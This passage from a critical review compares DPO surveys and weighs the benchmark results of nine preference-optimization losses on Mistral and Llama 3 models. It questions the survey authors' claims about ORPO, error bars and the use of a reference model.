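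Liu, Fang and colleagues write that the field "lacks systematic organization and comparative analysis" and call their survey the first comprehensive analysis focused on DPO. The claim to be first is hard to accept because they cite Xiao and colleagues in the same passage. Their point about comparative analysis is stronger, since the older survey had not tested anything. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, Xiao and colleagues still write that an in-depth review of DPO is lacking. In the introduction, they compare their survey with three general reviews of alignment from 2023.

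### Nine methods on the same benchmarks

Liu, Fang and colleagues trained four models with each of nine methods and averaged their scores on six benchmarks, which test reasoning, mathematics, science, knowledge and the ability to follow precise instructions. Two were base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which they first put through SFT and then trained using the existing answers in UltraFeedback as preference data. The other two were the Instruct versions, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. For these, the preference data came from the models' own answers to UltraFeedback's prompts.

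Two of the nine methods date from about the same time as DPO. One is RRHF. The other, SLiC-HF, uses the loss

max( 0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected) ) − λ log π(good answer)

where the good answer comes from the SFT data or is the model's own best-ranked attempt. The first part falls to zero once the chosen answer leads by the margin δ. Like IPO, SLiC-HF therefore has a point at which it stops pushing the two answers apart. It has no row in the table of losses by Xiao and colleagues.

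| Training | Reference model in the loss | Mistral base | Llama 3 base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | Yes | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | Yes | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| KTO | Yes | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| R-DPO | Yes | 26.0 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 38.5 |
| CPO | No | 26.4 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 38.6 |
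| ORPO | No | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | No | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| SLiC-HF | No | 27.5 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| RRHF | No | 25.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 38.7 |

Liu, Fang and colleagues write that ORPO has the highest average on both base models, but their table shows this only for Mistral. On the Llama 3 base model, ORPO comes fourth, behind SLiC-HF, KTO and SimPO. It comes last on Mistral Instruct and ties with KTO for last on Llama 3 Instruct.

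Even the Mistral result depends largely on one benchmark. About 60% of ORPO's lead over DPO comes from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The starting model scored only 3.4 on it, DPO raised this to 11.1, and ORPO raised it to 28.4. ORPO's built-in fine-tuning on the chosen answers may have helped a model that followed instructions so poorly, but it can't be the whole explanation, because CPO also rewards the chosen answer's probability and reached only 8.0. Averaged over the other three models, ORPO scores 34.8 and DPO 35.4.

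The Instruct results are more surprising. All nine methods made Mistral Instruct worse, and only RRHF improved the average for Llama 3 Instruct, by 0.1. Liu, Fang and colleagues call the improvements on these models "more nuanced", which is too favorable a description. The drop could be a small alignment tax, or these models may have had little left to gain from this kind of data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show why the base models did better, because they differed from the Instruct models both in their starting point and in who wrote the answers.

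The table also bears on the dispute over the reference model. On Mistral Instruct, every method with a reference model scored at least 34.0, and every method without one scored 33.7 or less. On Llama 3 base, however, three of the five methods without a reference model beat DPO, and SLiC-HF had the best score. Results on the other two models were mixed. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Xiao and colleagues drew from the experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan: a method can do without a reference model if something else keeps training stable, but whether doing so improves its results depends on the model being trained.

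In 30 of the 32 comparisons with DPO, the other method's average is within two points of DPO's. Liu, Fang and colleagues give one score per benchmark and no error bars. GPQA, the science test, has about 450 questions by their count, so a model that answers 30% of them correctly has a standard error of about two points on that test. They followed the setup of the SimPO paper and don't list the β used for each method, so it's hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better loss or better tuning.

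The benchmarks also leave out much of what preference training is meant to improve. Liu, Fang and colleagues list AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which compare or grade whole answers, but report no results on them. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, has the same average as DPO over the four models, 33.3. This suggests that the penalty does little harm to ability, but it doesn't show whether the penalty made answers shorter, because nobody measured their length.

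The choice of data may matter as much as the choice of loss. In the study by Djuhera and colleagues, switching datasets changed a Llama model's average score by 3.6 points. The nine losses compared here differed by up to 3.4 points on Llama 3 base when trained with one dataset. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that choosing a dataset probably deserves as much of a developer's time as choosing a loss.

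### How a later survey used it

Liu, Fang and colleagues first cite the survey by Xiao and colleagues next to the original DPO paper, as a general reference on what DPO is. Later they cite it as an earlier attempt to organise the field, and they criticise its research questions. They don't rely on any particular finding or number from it. Their criticism concerns only how the survey is arranged, and they don't mention the sign in the R-DPO loss or the dataset counts.

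The two teams share no authors, but both include people from Zhejiang University, Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba. A citation from a group without these ties would be better evidence that the survey is known outside its own institutions.

Liu, Fang and colleagues also link to a public list of papers on GitHub, which they promise to update continuously. The 2026 revision by Xiao and colleagues has no such link, so readers depend on further revisions for anything after September 2025.
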